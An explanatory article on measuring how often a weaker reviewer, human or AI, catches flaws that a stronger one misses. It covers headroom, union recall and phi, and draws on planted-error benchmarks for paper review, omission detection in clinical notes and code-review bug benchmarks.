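# Measuring whether weaker reviewers catch flaws that stronger reviewers miss

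## What a unique catch is and how it is counted

When two reviewers check the same work, the one who finds fewer flaws may still find some that the other missed. The work can be a program, a research paper or a record of what an AI system did, and each reviewer can be a person or a model. Researchers count those extra flaws to find out whether a person still adds anything when an AI reviewer finds more flaws.

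A reviewer can score higher than another and still leave most of the other's points unraised. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. On a score that combined correctness, significance and evidence, a reviewing agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. Yet a single AI reviewer raised only 27.1% of the points in a given human review, about the same share as a second human reviewer (25.8%). The AI reviewers probably left out some points because their instructions capped them at five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged 8.8.

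### The two-by-two table

A flaw here is a real defect in the work, and the answer key is the list of flaws that researchers use to score reviewers. A finding is one problem that a reviewer reports, whether or not it is real. Recall is the share of the flaws in the answer key that a reviewer finds. The stronger reviewer is the one that scores higher when each works alone on the same items. This ranking applies only to the task at hand, so a model can be the stronger reviewer of code but the weaker reviewer of contracts.

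Suppose the answer key lists 100 flaws. The stronger reviewer finds 70 of them, the weaker finds 40, and both find 32. Each flaw falls into exactly one of four cells: found by both reviewers, by only the stronger, by only the weaker, or by neither. The numbers above are enough to determine the count in each cell.

| | Weaker reviewer finds it | Weaker reviewer misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
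| **Stronger reviewer finds it** | 32 | 38 | 70 |
| **Stronger reviewer misses it** | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The 8 flaws at the lower left are the weaker reviewer's unique catches, meaning real flaws that it found and the stronger reviewer missed. The stronger reviewer has 38 unique catches. Union recall is the share of flaws that at least one reviewer found, which here is 32 + 38 + 8 = 78 of 100, or 78%. Adding the weaker reviewer raises recall from the stronger reviewer's 70% to 78%. Both reviewers missed the other 22 flaws.

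The lower-left cell, as a share of all items, is the headroom, which is 8% here. The term comes from *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026), which defines it as the share of questions that the weaker model gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls the same quantity the opportunity when a person might correct a model. Headroom is the gain an oracle combination would add to the stronger reviewer working alone. The oracle is an imaginary rule that picks the correct reviewer whenever at least one is correct. Nobody can run this rule, but it gives an upper limit on what choosing between the two reviewers could achieve.

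Percentages of unique catches mean little without their denominator. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) uses a "unique finding rate", which divides one reviewer's unique catches by all the real flaws that reviewer found. In the example, this rate is 8 out of 40, or 20%, while the same 8 flaws give a headroom of 8%. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) is a study of reviews of the instruction files that people write for coding agents. When a human and an AI reviewed the same AI-written file, the human caught a concern that the AI had missed in 109 of 139 cases, or 78%. A case counts if the AI missed even one such concern, so this figure is not comparable to a headroom of 8%.

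Song's experiment gives real counts for the same kind of table. It used 30 pieces of work (code modules, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors, for a total of 150. A fresh session of the model that had written the material found 56 of the errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. They found 35 in common and both missed 65. The weaker model therefore had 21 unique catches, a headroom of 14%, and the pair reached a union recall of 56.7%. In two further runs, the first model found only 37 and 29 errors, so a table from a single run is a rough estimate.

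With more than two reviewers, a reviewer's number of unique catches also depends on who the others are, since each added reviewer can turn someone else's unique catch into a shared one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, so the others caught 22 errors that the best one missed.

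### What chance overlap would give

A nonzero count of unique catches is weak evidence of anything. Two imperfect reviewers that differ at all will nearly always miss somewhat different flaws, and Song notes that their union recall then rises mechanically. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, checked this with 30 language models answering multiple-choice questions. In all 31,900 possible groups of two, three or four models, an oracle combination would have beaten the best member.

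It is more useful to compare the weaker reviewer's unique catches with the number expected if its successes were independent of the stronger reviewer's. In the example, the weaker reviewer finds 40% of all flaws. If it also found 40% of the 30 flaws that the stronger reviewer missed, it would have 12 unique catches, and union recall would be 82%. In general, union recall under independence is the sum of the two recalls minus their product, here 0.70 + 0.40 − 0.28 = 0.82. The weaker reviewer actually has 8 unique catches. It finds 32 of the 70 flaws that the stronger reviewer found (46%) but only 8 of the 30 that the stronger reviewer missed (27%). This suggests that some flaws are hard for both reviewers.

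Song's pair also falls short of the independence value. With recalls of 37.3% and 42.7%, independent reviewers would have a union recall of about 64%, but the observed figure is 56.7%. The two therefore can't be described as independent, but the shortfall isn't a reason against using both, since doing so still catches 21 extra errors.

The phi coefficient condenses the overlap into a single number between −1 and 1. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables, and *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) lists it among the standard measures of how much two classifiers differ. To compute it, multiply the "both" cell by the "neither" cell, subtract the product of the two "only one" cells, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

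phi = (32 × 22 − 38 × 8) / √(70 × 30 × 40 × 60) = 400 / 2,245 ≈ 0.18

A correlation of zero means that the two reviewers miss flaws independently, and a positive correlation means that they tend to miss the same flaws. The result is the same whether one correlates their finds or their misses. Shi and colleagues express the same dependence as a subtraction, which makes its effect on the headroom easier to see. Both reviewers miss 22% of the flaws, whereas independence would predict 30% of 60%, or 18%. The excess of 4 percentage points lowers the headroom from the predicted 12% to 8%.

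Phi can be misleading when the two reviewers differ a lot in recall. If the weaker reviewer's 40 finds were all among the stronger one's 70, the weaker reviewer would have no unique catches, but phi would be only a moderate 0.53. Other measures of difference between reviewers have a related problem. Kim found that the share of questions on which at least one of two models failed was close to a restatement of the models' average error rate (the rank correlation was 0.99 in groups of three). Phi is easiest to interpret when the reviewers are similarly accurate, as people and models were on the safety-related tasks that Shi and colleagues assembled. There, people's mistakes overlapped less with a model's (phi was 0.41) than the mistakes of the two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini, did with each other (0.60).

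### How the gap limits the headroom

Headroom also follows from two quantities that studies often report without the full table. One is the disagreement, the share of items that exactly one reviewer gets right. In the example it is 38 + 8 = 46. The other is the accuracy gap, 70 − 40 = 30. The flaws that both reviewers found drop out of the gap, which therefore equals 38 − 8. Subtracting the gap from the disagreement leaves the weaker reviewer's unique catches counted twice, and so:

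headroom = (disagreement − accuracy gap) / 2 = (46 − 30) / 2 = 8

The same arithmetic works on real data. Shi and colleagues compared Sonnet with small committees of human raters on 3,957 items. Sonnet was right on 65.3% and the committees on 62.5%, a gap of 2.8 points. Exactly one side was right on 28.2% of the items. Subtracting the gap from 28.2% and halving the result gives 12.7%, the share of items that only the committees got right, which Shi and colleagues report as the opportunity.

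At a fixed rate of disagreement, a wider gap leaves the weaker reviewer with fewer unique catches. If the disagreement stays at 46 and the gap shrinks to 10, the weaker reviewer has 18. If the gap grows to 40, it has 3, and at 46 it has none. Zhang and Shrestha found the expected pattern among 48 pairs of open-weight models, where pairs with a smaller gap tended to have more headroom (a correlation of −0.73).

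However, the gap alone does not determine the number of unique catches, because the amount of disagreement can vary. A reviewer that finds only 10 of the 100 flaws could in principle have 10 unique catches, if the stronger reviewer missed all of them. If the two reviewers' catches were independent, it would have 3. The maximum is the smaller of the number of flaws the weaker reviewer finds and the number the stronger one misses.

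In practice, a reviewer that finds fewer flaws overall can still catch some that a stronger reviewer misses. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) reports that a five-stage review process found 44.9% of the defects seeded in design documents, while a single reviewer starting fresh averaged 50.4% over three runs. Compared with each of those runs, the five-stage process caught 14 to 18 defects that the single reviewer missed, and the single reviewer caught 36 to 45 that the process missed. Shi and colleagues conclude that a less accurate judge can complement another judge better than a more accurate one does. Their human committees were less accurate overall than either Sonnet or Gemini, but corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of eight datasets.

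### Lists of flaws and verdicts

So far, the table has described reviewers who list flaws. Many studies instead ask reviewers for a verdict on each item, such as whether an answer is correct or whether an agent's plan is safe. The four cells then contain items, both flawed and sound, instead of flaws, and "finds it" becomes "judges it correctly". A weaker reviewer can now contribute by rejecting flawed work that the stronger reviewer passed or by clearing sound work that the stronger reviewer rejected.

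Combining the reviewers is also harder with verdicts than with lists of flaws. Two lists can be joined, though somebody then spends time on findings that turn out to be wrong. When two verdicts conflict, somebody has to decide which reviewer to believe. In the running example, always siding with the weaker reviewer would gain 8 correct verdicts and lose 38. Shi and colleagues use "risk" for the share of items where only the stronger reviewer is right, and "opportunity" for the share where only the weaker one is. In their comparison of human committees with Sonnet, the risk was 15.5% and the opportunity 12.7%. An oracle that always picked the correct verdict when the two differed would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, whereas following the committees every time would have lowered it to 62.5%. Majority voting is a poor substitute for an oracle, since it beat the best member in about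 10% of the three-model groups that Kim tested.

Verdicts can also hide unique catches. Two reviewers may recommend rejecting a paper for entirely different reasons, and a comparison of verdicts would count this as agreement. Kim and colleagues therefore judged individual criticisms. They add that verdicts are unreliable: when the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

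### Independent and assisted review

All the quantities above assume independent review, in which each reviewer works without seeing the other's findings. In assisted review, one reviewer sees the other's findings or answer before giving its own, as in OpenAI's 2024 study of critic models, where people worked with a model's critique of code. Assisted review is closer to how many teams work, but it measures how good the final result is. It cannot by itself fill in the table, because the assisted reviewer may have copied a flaw that it would not have found alone.

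Assistance can even raise the weaker reviewer's score while reducing the number of flaws that only it catches. Suppose the weaker reviewer in the example reads the stronger one's list first, then reports 60 of the 70 flaws on it and 3 of the 30 missing from it. Its recall rises from 40% to 63%, but its unique catches fall from 8 to 3. To detect this, Shi and colleagues report human accuracy separately for items the model got right and items it got wrong.

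One item shows how assistance can remove a unique catch. Raters had to pick which of two nearly identical chatbot replies a user had preferred. One reply ended with a question about a film the user had seen, and three raters working alone all correctly picked it. Three others, who saw candidate answers from Sonnet with a rationale that called the film question out of place, all picked the other reply, as did three raters assisted by Gemini. The item is a weak test of judgement because raters could not see the earlier conversation, where the film might have made sense. Still, it counted as "only the weaker reviewer is right" when raters worked alone and as "neither" when they had assistance.

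### What can imitate a real contribution

Even under independent review, the weaker reviewer's cell can contain flaws it caught without any distinctive skill, for three reasons. The first is luck, since the stronger reviewer might have found the same flaws on a second run. The second is false alarms, since a reviewer that flags nearly everything will hit some real flaws. Litvak, for one, did not measure false positives. The third is a biased answer key. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) points out that when researchers build the key from earlier human reviewers' comments, a valid finding that those reviewers missed can count against whoever reports it.

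## Planting known flaws and seeing who finds them

Researchers can plant flaws themselves so that the answer key doesn't depend on what earlier reviewers found. They take work they believe is sound, introduce flaws, record where each one is, and give the flawed version to every reviewer. OpenAI's critic-model study used bugs that contractors planted in code, but most of the experiments below use research papers.

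### From sound work to a table of catches

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, automated almost the whole procedure. They started with 74 papers in eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. A program scanned each paper's source file for places to put an error, such as equations, proofs, claims and descriptions of experiments. A language model then picked some of these places, wrote a faulty replacement for each and explained why it was wrong. Another program discarded edits that changed nothing or broke the file. A different language model discarded edits that looked like typos or did no harm, such as a changed parameter that was still within its permitted range. The remaining edits to each paper went into a single corrupted copy, and the record of their locations and the explanations of why they were wrong became the answer key.

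Every reviewer reads the same corrupted copy, and someone then has to match their findings to the list of planted errors. Nguyen and colleagues counted an error as found if a comment quoted the altered passage, at least approximately, and a model acting as judge rated the comment's explanation at least 3 out of 5 for identifying the same error. The explanation matters because a reviewer can object to the right sentence for the wrong reason. The matches show whether each reviewer found each flaw, and counting these results fills in the two-by-two table for any pair of reviewers.

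A model-written answer key also needs checking. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. A reviewer that correctly ignores a non-error loses credit, so some apparent misses in such an experiment are faults in the key.

Sound work to plant flaws in is also hard to find. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 over 2,500 published machine-learning papers. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them, with an average of 4.7 per paper. People examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 83.2%. Papers chosen for planting therefore probably contain errors of their own, and a reviewer gets no credit for reporting them. Planted flaws can therefore measure recall, but they can't show how many of a reviewer's other findings are wrong.

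To measure their checker's recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written. Co-authors know a paper well enough to be fairly sure that a change really is an error. The checker found 60.0% of the planted mistakes, averaged over three runs, with its reports reviewed by hand. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on wrong cross-references (53.8%). The experiment tested only one reviewer, so it doesn't show whether another would have caught any of the 40% that the checker missed.

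### Eleven entries on the same hundred errors

Litvak's benchmark does allow such a count. Litvak listed 62 types of error in experimental psychology, from statistical mistakes to faulty causal inference, and planted ten errors in each of ten papers. The first version was useless for ranking reviewers because the models found the errors too easily. Litvak then made the errors subtler, often by deleting text, such as a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis required and the sentence in another paper explaining how its main outcome was calculated. A language model matched the reviewers' comments to the list of planted errors, and Litvak spot-checked a few cases.

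The leaderboard has eleven entries. Nine are general-purpose models, some at two levels of reasoning effort (a setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering). The other two, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, are commercial review tools. The last column below gives the number of comments per error caught.

| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
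| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 5.6 |
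| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Together, the general-purpose models caught 91 errors, and the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. Litvak also combined the systems one at a time, starting with GPT-5.5 and each time adding the system that caught the most remaining errors. Refine.ink was added next, even though four other entries caught more errors on their own, so a system's individual rank was a poor guide to how many new errors it would add.

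Refine.ink found more of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did. But it and the other commercial tool together found only two errors that every general-purpose model missed. Refine.ink costs about $50 per paper, whereas the nine general-purpose entries together cost about $2. On these papers, anyone with access to several general-purpose models would have gained little by also paying for Refine.ink.

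Litvak says the combined total levels off quickly as more systems are added. Some flattening is inevitable, because the rule always adds the system with the largest remaining gain, so no later gain can be bigger than an earlier one. The rule also uses the results to choose each system, so its early gains are larger than a team could expect when picking reviewers in advance.

The gains could also be due to luck. Litvak tested this by running the general-purpose models on the papers three more times, and reports that the repeats found no additional errors. If so, GPT-5.5 could not find the 22 errors that it missed and other systems caught, at least at the settings used. However, Litvak gives no counts for the repeats and did not vary the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The result is also surprising given Song's experiment, in which one model found far fewer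 planted errors in two later runs than in its first. It isn't safe to assume that other models are as consistent as Litvak reports.

The benchmark also doesn't show how many false alarms came with the extra catches. The eleven entries wrote 3,641 comments in total, or about 39 for each of the 93 different errors they caught. Most errors were caught several times, and the individual scores add up to 589 catches. If each catch rests on one comment, about five in six comments matched no planted error. Some of those probably point to natural flaws in the papers and others are false alarms, but Litvak did not measure how many. No human reviewer took part, so the benchmark shows what one AI system adds to another but not what a person would add.

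### What six pooled models still missed

Nguyen and colleagues found similar numbers across a wider range of subjects. They tested the most expensive models on 24 of their papers using OpenAIReview, an open-source program that gives a model a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. GPT-5.5 caught 71.6% of the planted errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 68.1%, and four cheaper models caught between 33.0% and 55.8%. Together, the six models caught 83.3%, which is 11.7 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 alone (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 15.1).

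That interval reflects how much the gain varies between papers, but it doesn't account for luck within a run. The comparison is also between six reviews of each paper and one, so further runs of GPT-5.5 might have produced part of the 11.7-point gain.

The gain is also far smaller than independent reviewers would produce. If the six models had caught errors independently at their own rates, fewer than 1% of the errors would have escaped all six, but 16.7% did. The same calculation for Litvak's eleven entries gives a chance of about 1 in 6,500 that all of them would miss a given error, but they all missed seven of the 100. Some of the misses in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment may come from invalid items in the key, but the models clearly share many weaknesses. Adding another model of the same general kind is therefore an unreliable way to find the remaining errors.

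Recall varied greatly with the type of error. GPT-5.5 caught 85.2% of errors in experimental design or analysis and 83.3% of false claims, but only 47.3% of small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign. Reviewer3 caught only 26.5% of the errors, but like some other tools it makes only a handful of high-priority comments, which lowers its recall. In a separate comparison on unaltered papers, Nguyen and colleagues found that human and AI reviewers commented on largely different paragraphs, which is a reason to look at how people do on planted errors.

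### Planted errors and human referees

Medical editors used the same design long before language models. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested whether training improved the reviewers of the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They disguised three published trials, introduced 14 errors into each and sent them to reviewers, who knew the papers were part of a study. Two researchers working blind counted the errors each review reported.

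Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) later analysed which errors the 607 reviewers had found, in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They classed nine of the errors in each paper as major. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of these in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Training made only a slight difference.

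Reviewers' verdicts were related to the errors they reported. The error they spotted most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject. Finding more errors may have made reviewers more willing to reject, or reviewers who had already decided to reject may have written down more of what they noticed.

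The referees' 30% can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 71%, because the papers, the errors and the task were all different. A referee writes to help an editor decide, and may see no reason to go on listing problems after finding a fatal one. The 30% is also an average per referee, so it doesn't show how much a group of referees would find together. None of the three experiments with AI reviewers gave its altered papers to human referees, so they provide no count of the flaws that only a person caught.

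A recall of 30% could still be useful. A referee who found 30% of the errors independently of a model with 71% recall would catch about 9 errors per 100 that the model missed. That number would be lower if people and models found the same errors easy, as the pooled models evidently did, and higher if people were relatively good at finding a type of error that models tend to miss.

### Missing information

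Omissions are the best candidate for such a type. All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's benchmark were deletions of information. Litvak removed one paper's disclosures about preregistration (a plan for the study filed in advance) and its statement that the authors had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without them, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported the ones that worked, but no system raised this possibility. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about it, but did not test this with people.

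Seven errors are too few to establish a general weakness. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a much larger set in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They studied notes that AI programs write after listening to a medical consultation. A common check is to have another model, the judge, compare each note with the transcript. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error in one of them. In 298 pairs they removed a fact, and in the other 202 they added or altered something.

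They then counted how often a judge scored the flawed note lower than its clean version, with a tie counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and alterations but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Results were worse when judges had no clean version for comparison, as would be the case in practice. The best design that used numerical scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions, barely more than the 6.5% of clean notes it flagged.

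According to Fox and colleagues, the difference arises because the judge can check an added sentence against the transcript but has no sentence to check when a fact is missing. If so, giving the judge a list of facts to look for should help, and it did. A procedure that first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the sound notes. A single prompt telling the model to do the same flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. A weaker reviewer with a good checklist might therefore catch omissions that a stronger reviewer without one would miss, although both methods still missed most omissions.

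The original eight designs ran with reasoning switched off and a short limit on answers, to reflect real deployment budgets. A judge from Google's Gemini family showed the same gap between omissions and other errors, but one of its designs flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and fewer than 4% of sound ones, so the weakness is not equally severe in every model. It also appears in an easier task, an earlier test called AbsenceBench that Fox and colleagues describe. Models were given both the original and the edited document and still had much more trouble identifying deletions than insertions.

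It is less clear whether people share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. They call the comparison only indicative because the task and texts were different. The experiment was also small, with 20 physicians and only four messages with planted errors. Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service. If 5 of 20 people catch an error, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 47%, so a sizeable difference between omissions and other errors could have gone unnoticed.

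The physicians' results make it plausible that a person could catch omissions that models miss, even if that person finds few of the errors overall. But neither experiment tested people and models on the same missing facts, and the physicians missed most errors of both kinds.

### How the choice of flaws affects who looks useful

If reviewers differ in the types of flaw they catch, the mix of planted flaws can decide which reviewer looks stronger and how much the other adds. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model catches 70% of alterations but only 10% of omissions, while a person catches 30% of both, and that their catches are independent within each type. With 80 alterations and 20 omissions, the model would catch 58 flaws on average and the person 30, including about 13 that the model missed. With 20 alterations and 80 omissions, the model would catch only 22, and the person would still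 catch 30, including about 23 that the model missed.

| Omissions among the 100 flaws | Model finds | Person finds | Only the person finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 30 | 11 |
| 50 | 40 | 30 | 18 |
| 90 | 16 | 30 | 25 |

In the last row the person is now the stronger reviewer, although neither reviewer's ability has changed. Real work can contain many omissions. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Litvak spread the planted errors evenly across categories and says that the natural mix of errors in psychology papers is unknown.

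The human and AI results above also involve different kinds of flaw. The *BMJ* papers contained errors of method, such as biased randomisation. Bianchi and colleagues planted mistakes with a verifiable right answer, including miscalculations and wrong references, and told their checker to ignore experimental design choices. A checker could do well on these mistakes but badly on errors of method.

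Selecting flaws for difficulty introduces another bias. Litvak replaced the first set of errors because the models found them too easily. *SciReview*, a 2026 benchmark for AI reviewers of science, has experts write plausible conceptual errors, then sorts them into difficulty levels by testing them on several leading models. Filtering by difficulty keeps a benchmark hard, but it can make any reviewer not used in the filtering look unusually useful. In the earlier example, the stronger reviewer finds 70 of 100 flaws and the weaker finds 40. If researchers keep only the 30 that the stronger reviewer missed, its recall drops to zero, while the weaker reviewer still finds 8 of them. To count unique catches fairly, researchers need to choose the flaws before they know who misses them.

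Nguyen and colleagues warn that the models that wrote and filtered the planted errors may share biases with the models under review. The answer key could then over-represent mistakes that language models notice and leave out ones that only an expert would see, so the test would understate what a human reviewer adds.

A planted flaw can also be easier to detect than a natural one because the rest of the document still reflects the original. Nguyen and colleagues discarded changes to values that a paper never used again, since a reader could take them for typos. The changes they kept therefore tended to clash with something elsewhere in the paper, and a patient reader could find the clash without knowing the subject. A natural flaw may produce no clash if a paper's authors start from a wrong assumption and apply it consistently.

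Deletions have the opposite problem, because the missing information often survives elsewhere. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their clean clinical notes appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. When a full restatement survived, the best of the eight judge designs scored 0.53, close to guessing. A benchmark made only of clean deletions would leave out these harder cases.

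Litvak suggests correcting for an unrealistic mix of planted errors by estimating how common each type is in unaltered papers. If AI systems catch only 10% of the planted errors of one type, each natural error of that type they find would count as ten. The method fails for types that no system catches, because the systems find no natural examples to scale up. To estimate how common those errors are, someone has to find them in real work without relying on the systems under test.

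## Using flaws that people found in real projects

Software projects keep a record of flaws that people found in them. On GitHub, a developer proposes a change as a pull request, which shows the altered lines (the diff) with a short description. Other people comment, the developer revises the code, and a maintainer merges it into the project. If the merged code contains a bug, a user may report it months later, and someone writes another pull request to fix it. Researchers can use this history to pick a bug that people confirmed and fixed, restore the project to the version that still contained it, and give that version to an AI reviewer.

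Flaws found in real projects occurred naturally, so most concerns about planted flaws don't apply. But a project's history records only the flaws that somebody noticed, and whoever noticed them will score well on an answer key built from that history.

### Whoever supplies the key looks better on it

The clearest case is c-CRAB, a benchmark from Zhang, Ruan and colleagues' *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026). They took 234 concerns from human reviews of 184 pull requests and turned each one into an automated test that fails on the original code and passes once the concern is resolved. A coding agent then revised the code using each AI tool's review. Revisions based on a single tool's review passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the tests, and the four tools together reached 41.5%. The human reviewers score 100% because every test began as a human comment.

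Although the AI scores were low, two people who examined 92 of the AI comments, from six pull requests, judged 84% of them useful. Most of those useful comments probably received no credit because the key had no entry for them.

An answer key made only from human comments contains only flaws that people found. The two-by-two table can therefore include flaws that both people and the AI reviewer found and flaws that only people found, but not flaws that only the AI reviewer found or flaws that both missed.

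One remedy is to add valid issues found by models to the answer key. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started with 391 issues from human reviews of 200 pull requests. Six language models then reviewed the same changes, and 80 engineers checked the models' comments, which added 1,114 valid issues. The original reviewers' share of the key fell from 100% to 26%, although their reviews had not changed.

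The enlarged key favours models instead. It can't contain a flaw that the original reviewers and all six models overlooked, and all five models tested on the benchmark were among the six that helped to write it.

Human comments can also be wrong. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of research papers, points out that human reviews of the same paper sometimes contradict each other, so at least one must be mistaken. If the answer key treats every human comment as correct, an AI reviewer will lose marks for getting such a point right.

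### How CRBugBench collects its bugs

CRBugBench, the benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, combines bugs that human reviewers caught with bugs that they missed. Its 1,000 public tasks come from 98 open-source repositories. In half of these tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the merge, while in the rest it was discovered afterwards. Another 800 tasks come from two very large private repositories at one company.

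For the bugs caught before merging, the researchers started with 1.4 million review threads. They dropped comments by bots or the change's own author, as well as comments that the author rejected, then sampled up to 90 threads per repository. A language model removed comments that were not about bugs, such as those about style, naming or tests. Of the 8,639 sampled threads, 865 remained.

A fix for one of the later bugs doesn't show which earlier change caused it, so the researchers took the lines that each fix altered or deleted and looked up which pull request had last changed them. This method, called SZZ, can identify the wrong change, for instance if someone had only tidied the faulty line, so a language model checked whether the suspected pull request had introduced the bug. After a final screening, 689 cases remained. The researchers then sampled 500 tasks of each kind. They checked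 40 bugs from the pipeline by hand and judged 37 to be real bugs that a reviewer could have detected.

The AI reviewer gets the title and description of the pull request and the project as it stood at the time, without later history. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It writes a list of findings, ranked by severity. Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) then judge by majority vote whether each finding matches the known bug. The main score is the share of tasks in which at least one of the top five findings matches the bug.

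Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 71.9% of the bugs overall. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that surfaced later.

### Reworking the headline figure

According to the study, people alone catch 50% of the bugs, Opus 5 alone catches 71.9%, and the two together catch 82.1%. The 50% results from how the tasks were chosen and doesn't measure human skill. Half of the tasks were drawn from human review comments, on which people score 100%, and half from later reports, on which they score zero.

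The union includes the 50% of bugs that people caught by definition and the 64.2% of the other half that Opus 5 caught, so the total is 50 + 32.1 = 82.1%. Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs caught before merging, which make up half the set, so only people caught 10.2% of all the bugs.

| Share of all public tasks | Opus 5 finds the bug | Opus 5 misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People caught it before merging** | 39.8% | 10.2% | 50% |
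| **People missed it before merging** | 32.1% | 17.9% | 50% |
| **Total** | 71.9% | 28.1% | 100% |

On this set of bugs, human review added about 10 percentage points to the share of bugs that Opus 5 found. By the same calculation, it added more for each of the other models.

| Model | Finds, of bugs caught before merging | Finds, of bugs that surfaced later | Union with people | Only people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
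| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 68.2% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 74.5% | 17.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 73.3% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 82.1% | 10.2% |

Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026 and Opus 5 from July, so the share that only people caught fell by half in five months. That share also depends on how much of the AI's list someone reads. Opus 5's top ten findings include 86.0% of the bugs caught before merging, which would leave 7.0% that only people caught.

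The mix of bugs matters just as much. If Opus 5's two detection rates stayed the same but the proportions changed, the results would look like this:

| Bugs caught before merging | People | Opus 5 | Union | Only people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 71% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 72% | 82% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 77% | 93% | 16% |

People become the stronger reviewer once they catch more than about 76% of the bugs before merging. According to the study, the two kinds of bug were about equally common during the building of the benchmark (49.7% and 50.3%), but the balance would differ in projects with more or less thorough review. A project with careless reviewers would be near the top row, and the human contribution there would be small because of that carelessness.

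### What the history leaves out

The biggest gap is the bugs that nobody found. They would all go into the bottom row of the two-by-two table, which holds the bugs human reviewers missed, and would lower every percentage in the top row. If there were 50 undiscovered bugs for every 100 known ones, the share that only people caught would fall from 10.2% to 6.8%. Opus 5 might well have reported some of these bugs, but those reports don't count in the benchmark.

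The pipeline also discarded comments that the developer rejected or that turned out not to concern a bug, so the key contains none of people's false alarms. Opus 5 wrote about six findings per task, and usually no more than one could match the known bug. The rest may be real bugs or false alarms, but the benchmark doesn't distinguish between them. It has no bug-free pull requests either, so it can't measure how often a reviewer would object to sound code.

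Treating "people" as one reviewer also overstates what one person can do. The comments come from many reviewers, each of whom knew the project in question, and the benchmark doesn't measure what a single newly hired reviewer would catch. People often found the later bugs by using the software, which gave them information that isn't in the diff.

### Which bugs people caught

The study also compared the kinds of bug that people and AI reviewers caught, using a regression that adjusted for the size of the change, the programming language and other factors. People's odds of detecting a bug, relative to those of AI reviewers, were 2.7 times as high for maintainability problems as for ordinary functional bugs. Severe bugs and reliability bugs shifted the odds towards AI reviewers, multiplying people's relative odds by 0.45 and 0.59 respectively.

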